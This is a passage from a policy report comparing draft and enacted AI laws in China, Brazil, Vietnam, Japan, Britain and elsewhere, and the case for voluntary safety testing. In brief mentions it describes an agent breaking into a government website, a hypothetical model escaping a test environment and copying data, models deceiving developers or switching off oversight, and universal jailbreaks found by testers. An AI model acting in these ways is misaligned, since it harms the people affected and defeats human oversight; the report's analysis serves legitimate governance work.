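Article 56 also lets the companies interrupt operation when necessary, whereas the CASS model law requires listed providers to make human takeover possible. The government would carry out random inspections and tests and organise emergency drills. The drills would probably be more valuable than another written plan, because they would show whether the people named in the plan can stop the model.

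Article 77 could apply more widely than the chapter on critical AI. It requires developers of general AI to make it safe using value alignment (training that keeps a model's behaviour in line with human values) and other techniques. They must regularly assess its safety, according to its risks and capabilities, and report the results. The Chinese term for "general AI" can mean either "artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical system that matches people in most tasks, or "general-purpose AI". The draft defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that is usable in many fields. Today's leading chatbots fit this definition, so the article could impose frontier safety duties on every general-purpose model, without any threshold.

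Article 95 exempts free and open-source AI from the whole law, along with scientific research on AI and private use. A developer that released a frontier model's weights for free could argue that it had no duty to evaluate, register or report incidents for that release, although the law would still apply to its paid chatbot. Article 90 makes a foundation model provider share liability with customers if it knew or should have known about their illegal use and did nothing, but this rule also excludes open-source models.

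The exemption is far too broad for frontier models. It treats a student's small translation program the same as a model that can attack a power grid, and it removes duties in the very cases where the developer cannot correct a mistake after release. Zhang seems to have become more cautious. Zhang and Zhou Hui both signed the *Science* article that recommends more caution about frontier models. Its first author, Zhu Yue, also worked on version 3.0 of the model law. If the exemption were revised to follow the article, it would not cover frontier models.

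The penalties in Zhang's draft are slightly higher than those in the model law. A company that refuses to correct a breach could be fined 1 million yuan (about $140,000). For a serious breach, the maximum fine is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. The managers responsible would face fines of up to 1 million yuan each, and the authorities could bar them from senior posts at AI companies for a time.

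### Nanjing's basic law

The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, less than half the length of the two earlier drafts. Chen Kun proposed in 2025 that China adopt four parallel AI laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and use by public bodies. AI Safety in China explains that the Nanjing draft is the first of these, the basic law, and that its Article 2 leaves the details to more specific rules.

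Article 25 prohibits uses such as terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Article 26 lists high-risk activities. Most are defined by where the AI is used, such as in education, finance or court decisions, but one group is defined by what the AI can do. It covers AI that could cause systemic risk because it can spread content widely, make decisions automatically, produce deepfakes, mobilise people or bring about "cross-border diffusion".

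Automated decision-making could include an AI agent that breaks into computers, and cross-border diffusion could include the release of model weights. The rest of the list is closer to the concerns of China's internet regulator than to those of a biosecurity expert. The EU also uses the term "systemic risk", but these capabilities mostly concern the spread of content and influence.

Articles 29 to 36 divide duties among developers, providers, deployers and users. They set out a frontier developer's general responsibilities, but the tests it must run would be specified later, in the risk statute or a ministry's measures.

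### Zhejiang: matching the AI to the task

The Zhejiang draft starts from a different theory of danger. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital rule of law, argues that risk does not come from how powerful a machine is. In Sun's view it comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliably it thinks and what people ask it to do. The draft therefore grades three things:

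| What the draft grades | Levels | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to act | 4, from assistance to autonomous execution | Autonomy, access to tools, continuous operation, power to change its surroundings |
| Cognitive maturity | 4, from basic to "highly controlled" | Accuracy, robustness, recognition of abnormal inputs, security, scope for human takeover, control of behaviour |
| Task | 3, from low to high impact | Interests at stake, severity and likelihood of harm, number of people affected, reversibility |

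This gives 48 combinations. Sun would give a weak system easier work instead of banning it. For example, an AI that can work for days without supervision but often misses abnormal inputs might be suitable for sorting photographs but not for controlling a chemical plant. The draft presumes that tasks affecting life, health, liberty or public safety are high-impact. Developers would assess each version for a particular use and environment, and repeat the assessment when the system or its task changed.

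The approach is sensible for hospitals and factories. It also avoids a problem with fixed lists of risky sectors, which can treat a trivial tool and a life-critical one alike because both are medical. An essay on the theory, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), argues that anxiety about risk leads people to treat AI as uniform and demand early, strict and comprehensive regulation.

But the theory is a poor fit for the main dangers of frontier models. A developer does not know in advance which tasks millions of users will set. A model that reliably gave a criminal correct instructions for making a pathogen would be both able and accurate, so its danger would come from the power that Sun discounts. The factors on control of behaviour and human takeover address loss of control, if someone can test them. Sun concedes that the hardest questions remain open: how to measure cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts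 as a mismatch, and how the results affect liability.

Version 2.0, released on 7 November, adds rules for AI agents. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) reports that the person who gives an agent a task must be able to set its purpose, permissions and time limit. The agent may not widen its permissions by reinterpreting the task or calling other tools. Actions with serious or hard-to-reverse effects, such as transferring money, deleting important data or controlling equipment, need human confirmation or strict limits set beforehand. Companies must check the identity of tools, isolate login credentials and prevent agents from treating outside text as instructions.

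Users could also pause a task or withdraw permission, and every company involved would have to stop the actions under its control and inform the others. Li Wenlong, who drafted these rules, gave 杨 the example of a user who cancels a food order before payment. The notices between companies are relevant to frontier safety because an agent may start processes on several companies' systems, and stopping only the first would leave the rest running. But this is a consumer's right to stop one task. It would not give a regulator a way to shut down a model, and it would help little if the agent ignored the command.

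The companies involved would keep the records needed to investigate serious incidents, and would normally have 15 working days to answer a user's request for them. If an agent caused damage, each company would be liable according to its fault, control and contribution to the harm. If a model and a faulty payment system jointly caused an accident, this would work better than making one company pay for everything.

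### The four drafts side by side

The model law column shows version 1.0. A dash means that published accounts of the draft describe no specific rule.

| | CASS model law | Zhang Linghan's draft | Nanjing | Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category for the most capable models | Foundation models (Art. 43) and anything on the negative list (Art. 23) | Critical AI (Art. 50) and general AI (Art. 77) | High-risk activities (Art. 26) | Grades of ability, maturity and task |
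| Permit or filing | Permit if listed (Art. 24), otherwise filing (Art. 44) | Registration (Art. 53); licence only if another law requires it (Art. 49) | — | Entry conditions that depend on the grade |
| Evaluation | Testing before release (Art. 33); evaluation during development if listed (Art. 42) | Before release (Art. 42); yearly for critical AI (Art. 54) | — | By version, use and environment |
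| Incident reports | To users and authorities, no fixed deadline (Art. 34) | Promptly, no fixed deadline (Arts. 43 and 56) | — | Records for investigating serious incidents |
| Security | Data security system (Art. 25); resistance to attack (Art. 47) | Protection measures and a security unit (Arts. 51 and 52) | — | Isolated credentials and verified tools for agents |
| Emergency stop | Human takeover if listed (Art. 50); regulator can suspend (Art. 54) | Company may interrupt operation (Art. 56) | — | User can pause an agent's task |
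| Regulator | New National AI Office (Art. 12) | Existing departments, with a coordinating mechanism (Arts. 58 and 59) | — | — |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue (Art. 61) | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover (Art. 82) | — | — |

### What the scholars disagree about

By 2024 most Chinese academics in the field wanted to speed up AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules, according to the editor's note to *人工智能法* (2024), a symposium that included members of both early drafting teams. Two years later the disagreement had spread to whether China needs a general law at all. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one and that a systematic statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology, AI Safety in China reported.

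Colleagues at CASS are divided. Zhi Zhenfeng of its law institute told Legal Daily, in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), that China should keep making laws for particular fields and write a unified one once it understands the technology, its uses and the existing rules well enough. Over the next three to five years, Zhi would raise algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from ministry rules to a higher legal level. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang (2026), from the same institute, calls for a single dedicated law organised around trust, arguing that the scattered rules leave gaps and overlap.

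Several proposals fall between these positions. Dai Xin of Peking University argued in the Legal Daily interview for a framework that sets out the values everyone must consider and which authority decides what. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, favour a general law supplemented by specific ones, and warn that treating everything as a security matter would hurt innovation. Chen's four laws are a more elaborate version of the same idea.

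Frontier safety needs a clear power to examine a model before release, some duty that applies inside the laboratory, and a regulator with the staff to exercise that power and enforce that duty. A brief basic law could provide these in a few articles and leave the tests to standards, which China revises faster than statutes. The Nanjing draft is too general to provide them. Zhi's plan to raise the legal rank of existing procedures would strengthen the filing system but still not cover models that companies use only internally.

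The CASS approach of requiring permits is better for a small number of very dangerous models, because registration alone cannot stop a reckless project. But officials would have to judge models that do not exist yet, and they may favour large companies with good connections and experienced compliance staff. A short list of models that need permits would limit this problem. Zhang's approach is easier to run and would identify the important developers, but the authorities would mostly react to what companies tell them.

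Industry's influence has grown with each new drafting group. Scholars interviewed in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (易 and 单, 2026) said that the Zhejiang draft responds to companies' complaints about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. Such relief need not weaken frontier safety. One good assessment that several agencies accept would save companies money and leave more time for difficult tests. Removing pre-launch checks from the most capable models could weaken safety, and large companies would benefit most.

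### Where the drafts go further than EU and US law

Neither the EU nor any of the three American states requires a permit to develop a frontier model, so the negative list is the strictest proposal of all. The independent supervisory body in Article 43 of the model law would be a stronger outside check than California's disclosure rules and a more continuous one than Illinois's annual audit. Zhang's draft goes further by naming value alignment as a legal duty and punishing individual managers.

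Both early drafts would allow larger fines than the EU does. If the authorities counted worldwide revenue, the American developer with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $400 million under the model law and $500 million under Zhang's draft, compared with $300 million in the EU. Neither draft specifies whether worldwide revenue counts.

The drafts are weaker on what the safety work must include. Neither early draft lists biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control among the risks a developer must test for, while the EU code requires signatories to assess all three. Zhang's draft would let a company do every assessment itself, whereas the EU code normally requires independent evaluators as well. Both drafts mention security in general terms, but neither expressly requires protecting model weights from theft. Their incident rules set no fixed deadlines, and neither draft has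 an equivalent of California's rule on models that deceive their developers.

Zhang's draft differs most from EU and Californian law in its treatment of open-weight models, which it would not cover at all if they were free. Several of China's strongest developers publish their models' weights, so if the legislature copied the draft's Article 95 unchanged, many of the country's most capable models would fall outside its AI law.

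## Laws and bills in Brazil, Vietnam, Japan, the United Kingdom and other countries

Brazil's Senate has passed a bill with safety duties for general-purpose models, but the Chamber of Deputies has not voted on it. Vietnam's October 2025 draft included similar duties, but the law that the National Assembly passed two months later does not. None of the other countries in the table has a statute with separate duties for frontier developers.

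| Country | Position in December 2026 | Duties specific to general-purpose or frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 awaits a vote in the Chamber of Deputies | In the bill, for models with systemic risk |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence in force since 1 March 2026 | None, but general incident duties apply |
| Japan | AI promotion act fully in force since September 2025 | None |
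| Taiwan | AI Basic Act in force since January 2026 | None |
| Kazakhstan | AI law in force since January 2026 | None |
| United Kingdom | No AI statute; promised frontier bill not published | None; voluntary testing |
| Canada | AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | None; voluntary code |
| India | Government guidelines of November 2025 | None |
| Australia | Existing laws; government plans compulsory incident reports | None yet |

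### Brazil's duties for models with systemic risk

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 started as a draft by a commission of jurists, who finished it in December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Their text had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Senate's temporary committee on AI added them in 2024.

The Senate's text defines a general-purpose system as one built on a model trained on large datasets, able to do many different tasks, including some its developer did not train it for. It defines generative AI as a model made to produce or substantially change text, images, audio, video or software code. "Systemic risk" means possible harm from such systems with a significant effect on individual or social fundamental rights. Brazil's constitution lists life, security and property among these rights, so the definition is broad enough to cover a pathogen or an attack on a power grid,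 although the bill names neither.

The duties come in two steps. Every developer of general-purpose or generative AI first makes a preliminary assessment of the expected level of risk, including any systemic risk, based on the uses it can reasonably expect. If it finds systemic risk, it must do the following before commercial release:

- describe the model;
- document the tests and analyses it carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks;
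- document the risks that remain after development;
- use only data collected and processed lawfully, and publish a summary of the training data;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies that build on the model.

The bill also covers serious incidents involving any AI system. Companies would have to report danger to life or physical safety, interruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The regulator would set the reporting deadline later.

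Much of this wording, including the duty to document risks that the developer could not remove, follows an amendment on foundation models that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The EU then replaced that amendment with its current rules on systemic risk. Brazil's bill therefore combines the EU's term "systemic risk" with an older and looser set of duties. The bill contains no compute threshold, and the developer makes the first judgment on whether its model has systemic risk, so a developer that wants to avoid the second step has a reason to assess the risk as low.

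The testing duty is weak as well. A developer must record its tests, but the bill does not specify which dangers to test for or how thoroughly. A company that asked its model 50 simple questions about explosives and accurately recorded the answers could argue that it had complied. The qualification that testing should be "appropriate and technically feasible" would help its argument. The model rules also do not require outside evaluators or protection of the weights against theft, both of which the EU code of practice covers.

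The bill excludes research, testing and development of systems that the developer does not put on the market or offer as a service, so a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research would probably be exempt, as it is under China's Interim Measures.

The maximum fine is 50 million reais for each violation and, for a company, 2 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil. A developer with Brazilian revenue of 1 billion reais could therefore be fined up to:

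2% × 1 billion reais = 20 million reais

At an illustrative rate of five reais to the dollar, a fine of 20 million reais is $4 million. The limit of 50 million reais, or $10 million, applies once Brazilian revenue exceeds 2.5 billion reais. A frontier developer with most of its sales elsewhere would face a far smaller fine than in the EU, which counts worldwide turnover. But the Brazilian regulator could also suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, which would be a stronger sanction against a company that wants to keep its Brazilian customers.

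### What the Senate changed, and the wait in the Chamber

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The last dispute was about social media. Some passages would have required AI systems to respect the "integrity of information" and combat disinformation, and the opposition thought they could lead to censorship. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some of these passages as part of a deal between the government and the opposition, Brasil de Fato reported. The algorithms that social networks use to choose and recommend content were also removed from the list of high-risk systems.

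Another late change made the preliminary assessment an optional good practice for most AI, but kept it compulsory for general-purpose and generative systems. The compromises made the bill less demanding for social networks and ordinary AI companies but kept the duties for systemic risk.

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had handled Brazil's tax reform, as rapporteur, and a special committee began work on 20 May. Such committees normally last 40 plenary sittings, but the Chamber can extend them (Congresso em Foco). This one had held 12 public hearings by 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

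The Senate's bill also had a constitutional problem. It created a new regulatory system, but in Brazil only the president may propose laws that create executive bodies or give them new functions. The executive therefore sent a companion bill to create the national system for AI regulation and governance. In May, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected both bills to return to the Chamber's agenda. It also warned that a law meant to bring predictability could instead create uncertainty if the Chamber left the text unchanged.

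The vote did not take place. In June Motta said that the Chamber was still writing its text and wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026). No vote appears to have taken place by early December.

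Motta had a practical reason to consult the Senate, because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the senators, who can accept or reject the changes. The bill can continue after a new Congress takes office in February 2027, since the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills from the Senate at the end of a term. The deputies may still replace the text completely, including the rules on general-purpose models.

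The delay matters less for frontier testing than for rights in recruitment or credit, because a developer that already follows the EU code would have nearly all the documents the Brazilian bill requires. The bill would give Brazil a regulator that can demand those documents and a right to be notified of serious incidents, neither of which it now has for AI in general.

### Vietnam's lost tier

Vietnam completed the process much faster. The Ministry of Science and Technology consulted on a draft law until 20 October 2025 and planned for it to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Quốc hội, 2025), a version dated 6 October that bears the National Assembly's name, contained three articles on general-purpose models that closely resembled the EU rules.

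Under Article 22 of the draft, a general-purpose model would have systemic risk in any of three cases:

- its cumulative training compute exceeded a threshold, which the government would set within six months of the law taking effect;
- it had a significant actual impact in Vietnam, judged by its number of users, its fields of use or its capacity to spread harmful content;
- a National AI Committee designated it on qualitative grounds, even if it was below the threshold.

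Any one of the Vietnamese conditions would have been enough, whereas South Korea's must all be met. The Vietnamese test could therefore have covered a model below the compute threshold if it was dangerous or widely used. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have had to notify the authorities before launch, and could have argued on technical grounds that the model posed no systemic risk.

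Article 21 would have required developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised methods, carry out adversarial testing, monitor and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents promptly, and secure the models and their infrastructure. Open-source developers would have been exempt from two documentation duties, but only if their models had no systemic risk. This exemption was narrower than the one in Zhang Linghan's proposal for China. The drafters soon added a provision allowing the authorities to suspend a model or ban it from the Vietnamese market.

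Vietnam's National Assembly passed the country's first AI law on 10 December 2025, with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025). In the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law mentions general-purpose models only as technology for the state to fund, build and share, so it sets no safety obligations specific to them.

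| Subject | Draft of 6 October 2025 | Law and Decree 142 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules classify | AI systems and general-purpose models | AI systems only |
| Evaluation | Standard methods and adversarial tests for models with systemic risk | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems |
| Notice before launch | Required above the compute threshold | Required for medium- and high-risk systems |
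| Help for companies that build on a model | Model provider supplies documents and warnings | No specific duty on the model provider |
| Serious incidents | Prompt report | First report within 72 hours or five working days |
| Activities abroad | Covered if the results affect the market or users in Vietnam | Foreign organisations covered if they take part in AI activities in Vietnam |

The published record does not explain why the model rules were removed. By late November the draft had 36 articles, and the minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented it as a flexible "framework law". According to *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (Ninh Gia, 2025), the National Assembly's science committee asked for fewer itemised requirements before launch and a strong shift to supervision afterwards, but also for a longer list of prohibited acts and clearer principles on liability. This advice is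 consistent with dropping a chapter on pre-launch testing, but the ministry may have dropped the chapter before the committee gave it.

Vietnam probably faced little domestic pressure to keep it. No Vietnamese company is known to train models near the EU or Korean thresholds, so the duties would have applied almost entirely to foreign developers. Vietnam would have needed specialists to read their evaluations. It could also expect those developers to do much of the same work for the EU anyway, although Vietnam has no right to see that work.

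### What still binds a frontier developer in Vietnam

The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems are those on a list that the prime minister's office issues. The first list, Decision 33/2026, took effect on 15 August 2026 and has 46 entries, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026). VOV's *Ban hành danh mục hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026) reports that the entries cover six fields: education, ethnic affairs and religion, health, banking, legal proceedings and transport.

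Vietnam's Decree 142/2026 has been in force since 1 May. Article 6 applies the classification requirement to AI systems, and to a model only when it is a component of a particular system, as the newspaper lawyers quoted in Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* explain. A developer that sells access to a frontier model therefore does not have to classify the model itself, however capable it is.

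Suppose an American developer offers its model to a hospital in Hanoi, and a local company builds a diagnostic system on it. If the system is on the list, the local company must assess it, manage its risks and ensure that people can intervene. The company will need to know how the model behaves on medical questions. The October draft would have required the American developer to supply information about the model's abilities and limits. Under the law as passed, the local company has to negotiate for that information in its contract.

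If the American developer also offers its own chatbot in Vietnam, it is the provider of a system. The chatbot would probably be medium-risk at most, because that category concerns users who do not realise they are dealing with AI. The company would classify the chatbot itself and, if the risk was medium, notify the ministry before launch. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes this notice as a self-declaration, after which the national portal automatically issues an identification code. The provider normally does not have to disclose source code, parameters or raw training data. In June the portal had not opened, and the government had not announced a formal alternative.

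The law's incident rules are its most useful part for frontier safety. Article 12 applies to developers as well as providers, whatever the level of risk. After a serious incident, they must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The definition of a serious incident covers events that only pose a risk of significant harm, including harm to cybersecurity. It is broader than the definition in the Korean draft, which requires actual harm.

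The decree requires a first report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for other serious ones, and a follow-up report within 15 days. If a developer in Hanoi found at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027 that its model had left a test environment and copied another company's customer data, its first report would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 14 January if the incident was urgent, and otherwise by Monday 18 January.

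The law might cover such a test even if the model had not been released. The October draft excluded internal research and testing, but the shorter final text applies to research and development and excludes only defence, security and cryptographic work. The developer could still argue that an experiment is not the "operation" of an AI system. A developer in California would have a stronger argument, because it could deny taking part in AI activities in Vietnam.

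The duty to suspend or recall a system fits open-weight models as poorly as South Korea's monitoring duty does.

Article 7 bans obstructing, disabling or falsifying the human oversight that the law requires. The ban would apply to an engineer who switched off a required control, but it does not oblige developers to test whether a model might switch off the control on its own.

The law leaves the size of administrative fines to the government. Its rule on damages is stricter than China's. If a listed high-risk system causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, the company using it must compensate the victim and can then seek repayment from the provider or developer. This gives a hospital a reason to question vendors closely before buying a system, but it does not address a general chatbot that helps someone write malware.

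Companies whose systems were already operating before March 2026 have more time to comply. Their deadline is 1 March 2027, or 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

### Laws that mainly promote AI

Vietnam's legislators took their safeguards from the EU and South Korea and their support for industry from approaches like Japan's, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Japan's law has almost none of these safeguards. Parliament passed the Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technologies on 28 May 2025, and the last parts took effect on 1 September. The Act set up an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan for AI.

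Two provisions concern companies. Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 tells the government to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights, and to use its findings to guide and advise companies. The Act has no fines, no compulsory tests and no power to order a model off the market. A frontier developer that refuses to cooperate faces no penalty under the Act.

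Guidance can still work on a company that cares about its reputation in Japan. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards after users made sexualised images of real people with its Grok chatbot. Regulators in several other countries made similar requests at the time. Such a request depends on harm the public can see. It would be much less effective against a company that had skipped a test for biological risks, because the government would probably not know about it.

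Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the president promulgated it on 14 January 2026. The Act sets principles for government policy, such as human autonomy, safety and transparency. It instructs the digital ministry to develop a system for classifying risks, and gives government agencies two years to review their existing laws. To protect innovation, it exempts research done before a product is applied from the rules on liability. The Act does not itself penalise companies or impose frontier AI duties, though a later rule could impose such duties by building on the risk classification.

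Kazakhstan's law is the most demanding of the three. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it on 17 November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It bans certain uses, including manipulation and social scoring, and requires labels on synthetic content. Owners of AI systems must manage risks and take measures to keep the systems safe and reliable, and they must provide more documentation for systems whose failure would have greater effects. These duties could apply to a frontier developer that runs its own service in the country. They do not depend on compute or dangerous abilities, so the same wording covers a bank's credit model and a system able to find software vulnerabilities.

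### Britain's promised bill

The United Kingdom built technical capacity first and still has no frontier AI law, whereas Vietnam legislated first. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim more cautiously. No bill followed, and by June 2025 ministers were planning a broader one that would also cover copyright.

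In September 2026 a UK parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first. In a speech on 30 November, he asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

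An agreement among the G20 could include both the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, while a British law could reach those companies only through their business in Britain. But a compact of principles would not bind companies until governments wrote it into their own laws, and negotiating it could take years. The EU and California legislated without waiting for one. Britain could require disclosure and independent checks at home while it negotiated, which would give it a working example to show the other countries.

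### Canada, India and Australia

Canada came closer to passing a law. Its government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, and in November 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks before release, test whether their measures worked, make human oversight possible and report serious harm. Parliament had not voted on the changes when its session ended on 6 January 2025 and the bill lapsed. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, did not want to reintroduce the bill in full.

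Canada is left with a voluntary 2023 code for advanced generative AI and a safety institute that does research. Neither gives the government a right to test a model. The code calls for signatories to assess risks and use adversarial testing, so it overlaps with the lapsed amendments, but a company can leave it without breaking the law.

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to the public. The ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors protested. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and propose a national database of AI incidents. India has since introduced binding rules for synthetic images, audio and video online, but they do not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

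Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" in September 2024, including risk management, testing and record-keeping. They would have applied to high-risk uses and to all advanced general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee every use of such a model. In November 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute, and in December it chose to rely on existing laws instead of the guardrails. Ministers have partly reversed that choice in response to an OpenAI agent's break-in at a government website in 2026, and now plan to make incident reports compulsory. This plan concerns what companies do after an incident, rather than the preparation the guardrails would have required.

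Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, which adopts much of the EU's market law. In June 2025 its government published a draft law to adopt the EU AI Act, including the duties for general-purpose models. A developer that already complied in the EU would have little new safety work to do, and Norway would not need its own threshold or test.

### Is voluntary testing enough?

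Britain offers the best evidence on this question because it has tested frontier models longest without a law. In November 2023, leading developers agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park that governments should be able to test their models before release. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute that month, building on a team that had received £100 million in initial funding, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is not a regulator and cannot demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a launch.

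Supporters of this arrangement first cite the access it gives the institute. Companies have shared unreleased models and details of how their safeguards work, which helps testers find weaknesses faster than an ordinary user could. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. A company may share such information more freely with a technical partner than with an authority that could use it to impose a fine. South Korea's ministry, which operates under a statute, mainly receives documents that developers have written about themselves.

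Speed is another advantage. The institute was testing models in 2024, while the EU's duties for systemic risk began only in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The institute can also change a test as soon as a new danger appears, whereas China would have to revise a national standard.

The third argument is expertise. Governments rarely employ people who can attack a frontier model's safeguards, but the institute recruited some from the leading laboratories. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said the institute had found "universal jailbreaks", methods that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts took to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

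In 2025 the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses its tests had found in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI used the reports to strengthen its defences. This is better evidence that the system works than the number of models tested, because it shows what a developer did with the results. The comparison of 10 minutes and seven hours is encouraging too, though it covers only one area of risk and two models. Other developers may not have made similar improvements.

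The argument against voluntary testing is that companies can choose not to cooperate. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access to their models before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later confirmed that the institute had received the model only after the public did. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its commitments, which Google denied. Whether or not Google broke them, the institute could not check the model for serious problems before anyone could exploit them.

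Cooperation has improved since 2024, so the early record should not count for too much. But developers still decide which version of a model the institute sees, for how long and with what information. A company racing a competitor could offer three days instead of three weeks. It could also withhold a model it used only internally, and neither customers nor the public would notice. Companies have the strongest reason to stop cooperating when they expect bad results, so their cooperation on ordinary launches is weak evidence that they would cooperate on a dangerous one.

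This objection applies only partly to open-weight models. When the institute tested Kimi K3 in August 2026, it did not need Moonshot's permission because anyone could already download the model. But the test came too late to prevent the release.

Parliament could make access compulsory without turning the institute into a regulator with a fixed list of tests. It could require developers above some threshold to give the institute each new model a set number of weeks before release or extensive internal use, have another body enforce the duty, and let the institute choose the tests. The most serious risk of such a law is that companies might share only the minimum. The EU's approach reduces that risk by starting with talks and reserving formal demands for companies that refuse. Britain now holds talks with companies and has people to test the models, but it cannot make a formal demand if a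 company refuses.

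## How draft rules have changed and what that implies for pending laws

A Chinese regulator's draft is a good guide to which subjects the final rule will cover, but much less so to how strict it will be. In the three sets of AI measures compared below, regulators kept the basic procedures, mostly softened duties that companies would have struggled to meet, and tightened a few others. South Korea kept its compute threshold but made concessions elsewhere. All of these are administrative rules, and China's statutes have followed a different pattern.

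### The generative AI measures of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 13 July. DigiChina describes the revision as significant, and a comparison of the articles in the two texts supports that description.

| Subject | April draft | July final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt if not offered to the public (Art. 2) | Scope narrowed |
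| Security assessment | All public services (Art. 6) | Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) | Softened |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Effective measures to improve accuracy (Art. 4) | Softened |
| Quality of training data | Provider guarantees accuracy and diversity (Art. 7) | Effective measures to improve them (Art. 7) | Softened |
| Retraining after prohibited output | Within three months (Art. 15) | No deadline (Art. 14) | Softened |
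| Excessive use | Prevent it among all users (Art. 10) | Prevent it among minors (Art. 10) | Softened |
| Users' real identity | Provider must check (Art. 9) | No such duty | Dropped |
| Fines where no other law applies | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) | Dropped |
| Provider's responsibility for output | Yes (Art. 5) | Yes (Art. 9) | Kept |
| Explaining training data to officials | Yes (Art. 17) | Yes (Art. 19) | Kept |
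| Reporting illegal content to officials | No such duty | Yes (Art. 14) | Added |
| Blocking unlawful foreign services | No such power | Yes (Art. 20) | Added |

The regulator also kept the bans on discriminatory output and the duty to label synthetic content.

Most of the softened duties changed from requiring a result, such as accurate content, to requiring an effort to achieve it. No developer could guarantee in 2023 that a chatbot would always be accurate, and none can now, so every provider would have broken the law under the draft.

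Two of the concessions were smaller than they look. The regulator reads "public opinion attributes" so broadly that most general chatbots still need an assessment. Separate 2023 rules on deep synthesis (AI-altered or AI-generated media) also still require real-name verification, as Legal 500 notes.

The research exemption matters most for frontier safety. The draft referred to developing and using generative AI products to serve the public, which left it unclear whether the rules covered development work on its own. The final text made clear that laboratories are exempt when they do only that work.

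### Ethics review: little change, and some of it stricter

China's industry ministry and ten other bodies drafted the ethics measures and published them for comment in August 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Draft AI Technology Ethics Rules for Public Comment* partially translates them. A committee would review projects for criteria such as fairness, transparency and whether people could interrupt the system. It would decide on most projects within 30 days and on emergencies generally within 72 hours.

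The final text of 2 April 2026 is largely the same, according to AI Safety in China. The changes it reports are these:

- **Tightened:** the draft told institutions to set up ethics committees "where conditions permit", and the final text removes that qualification (Article 9).
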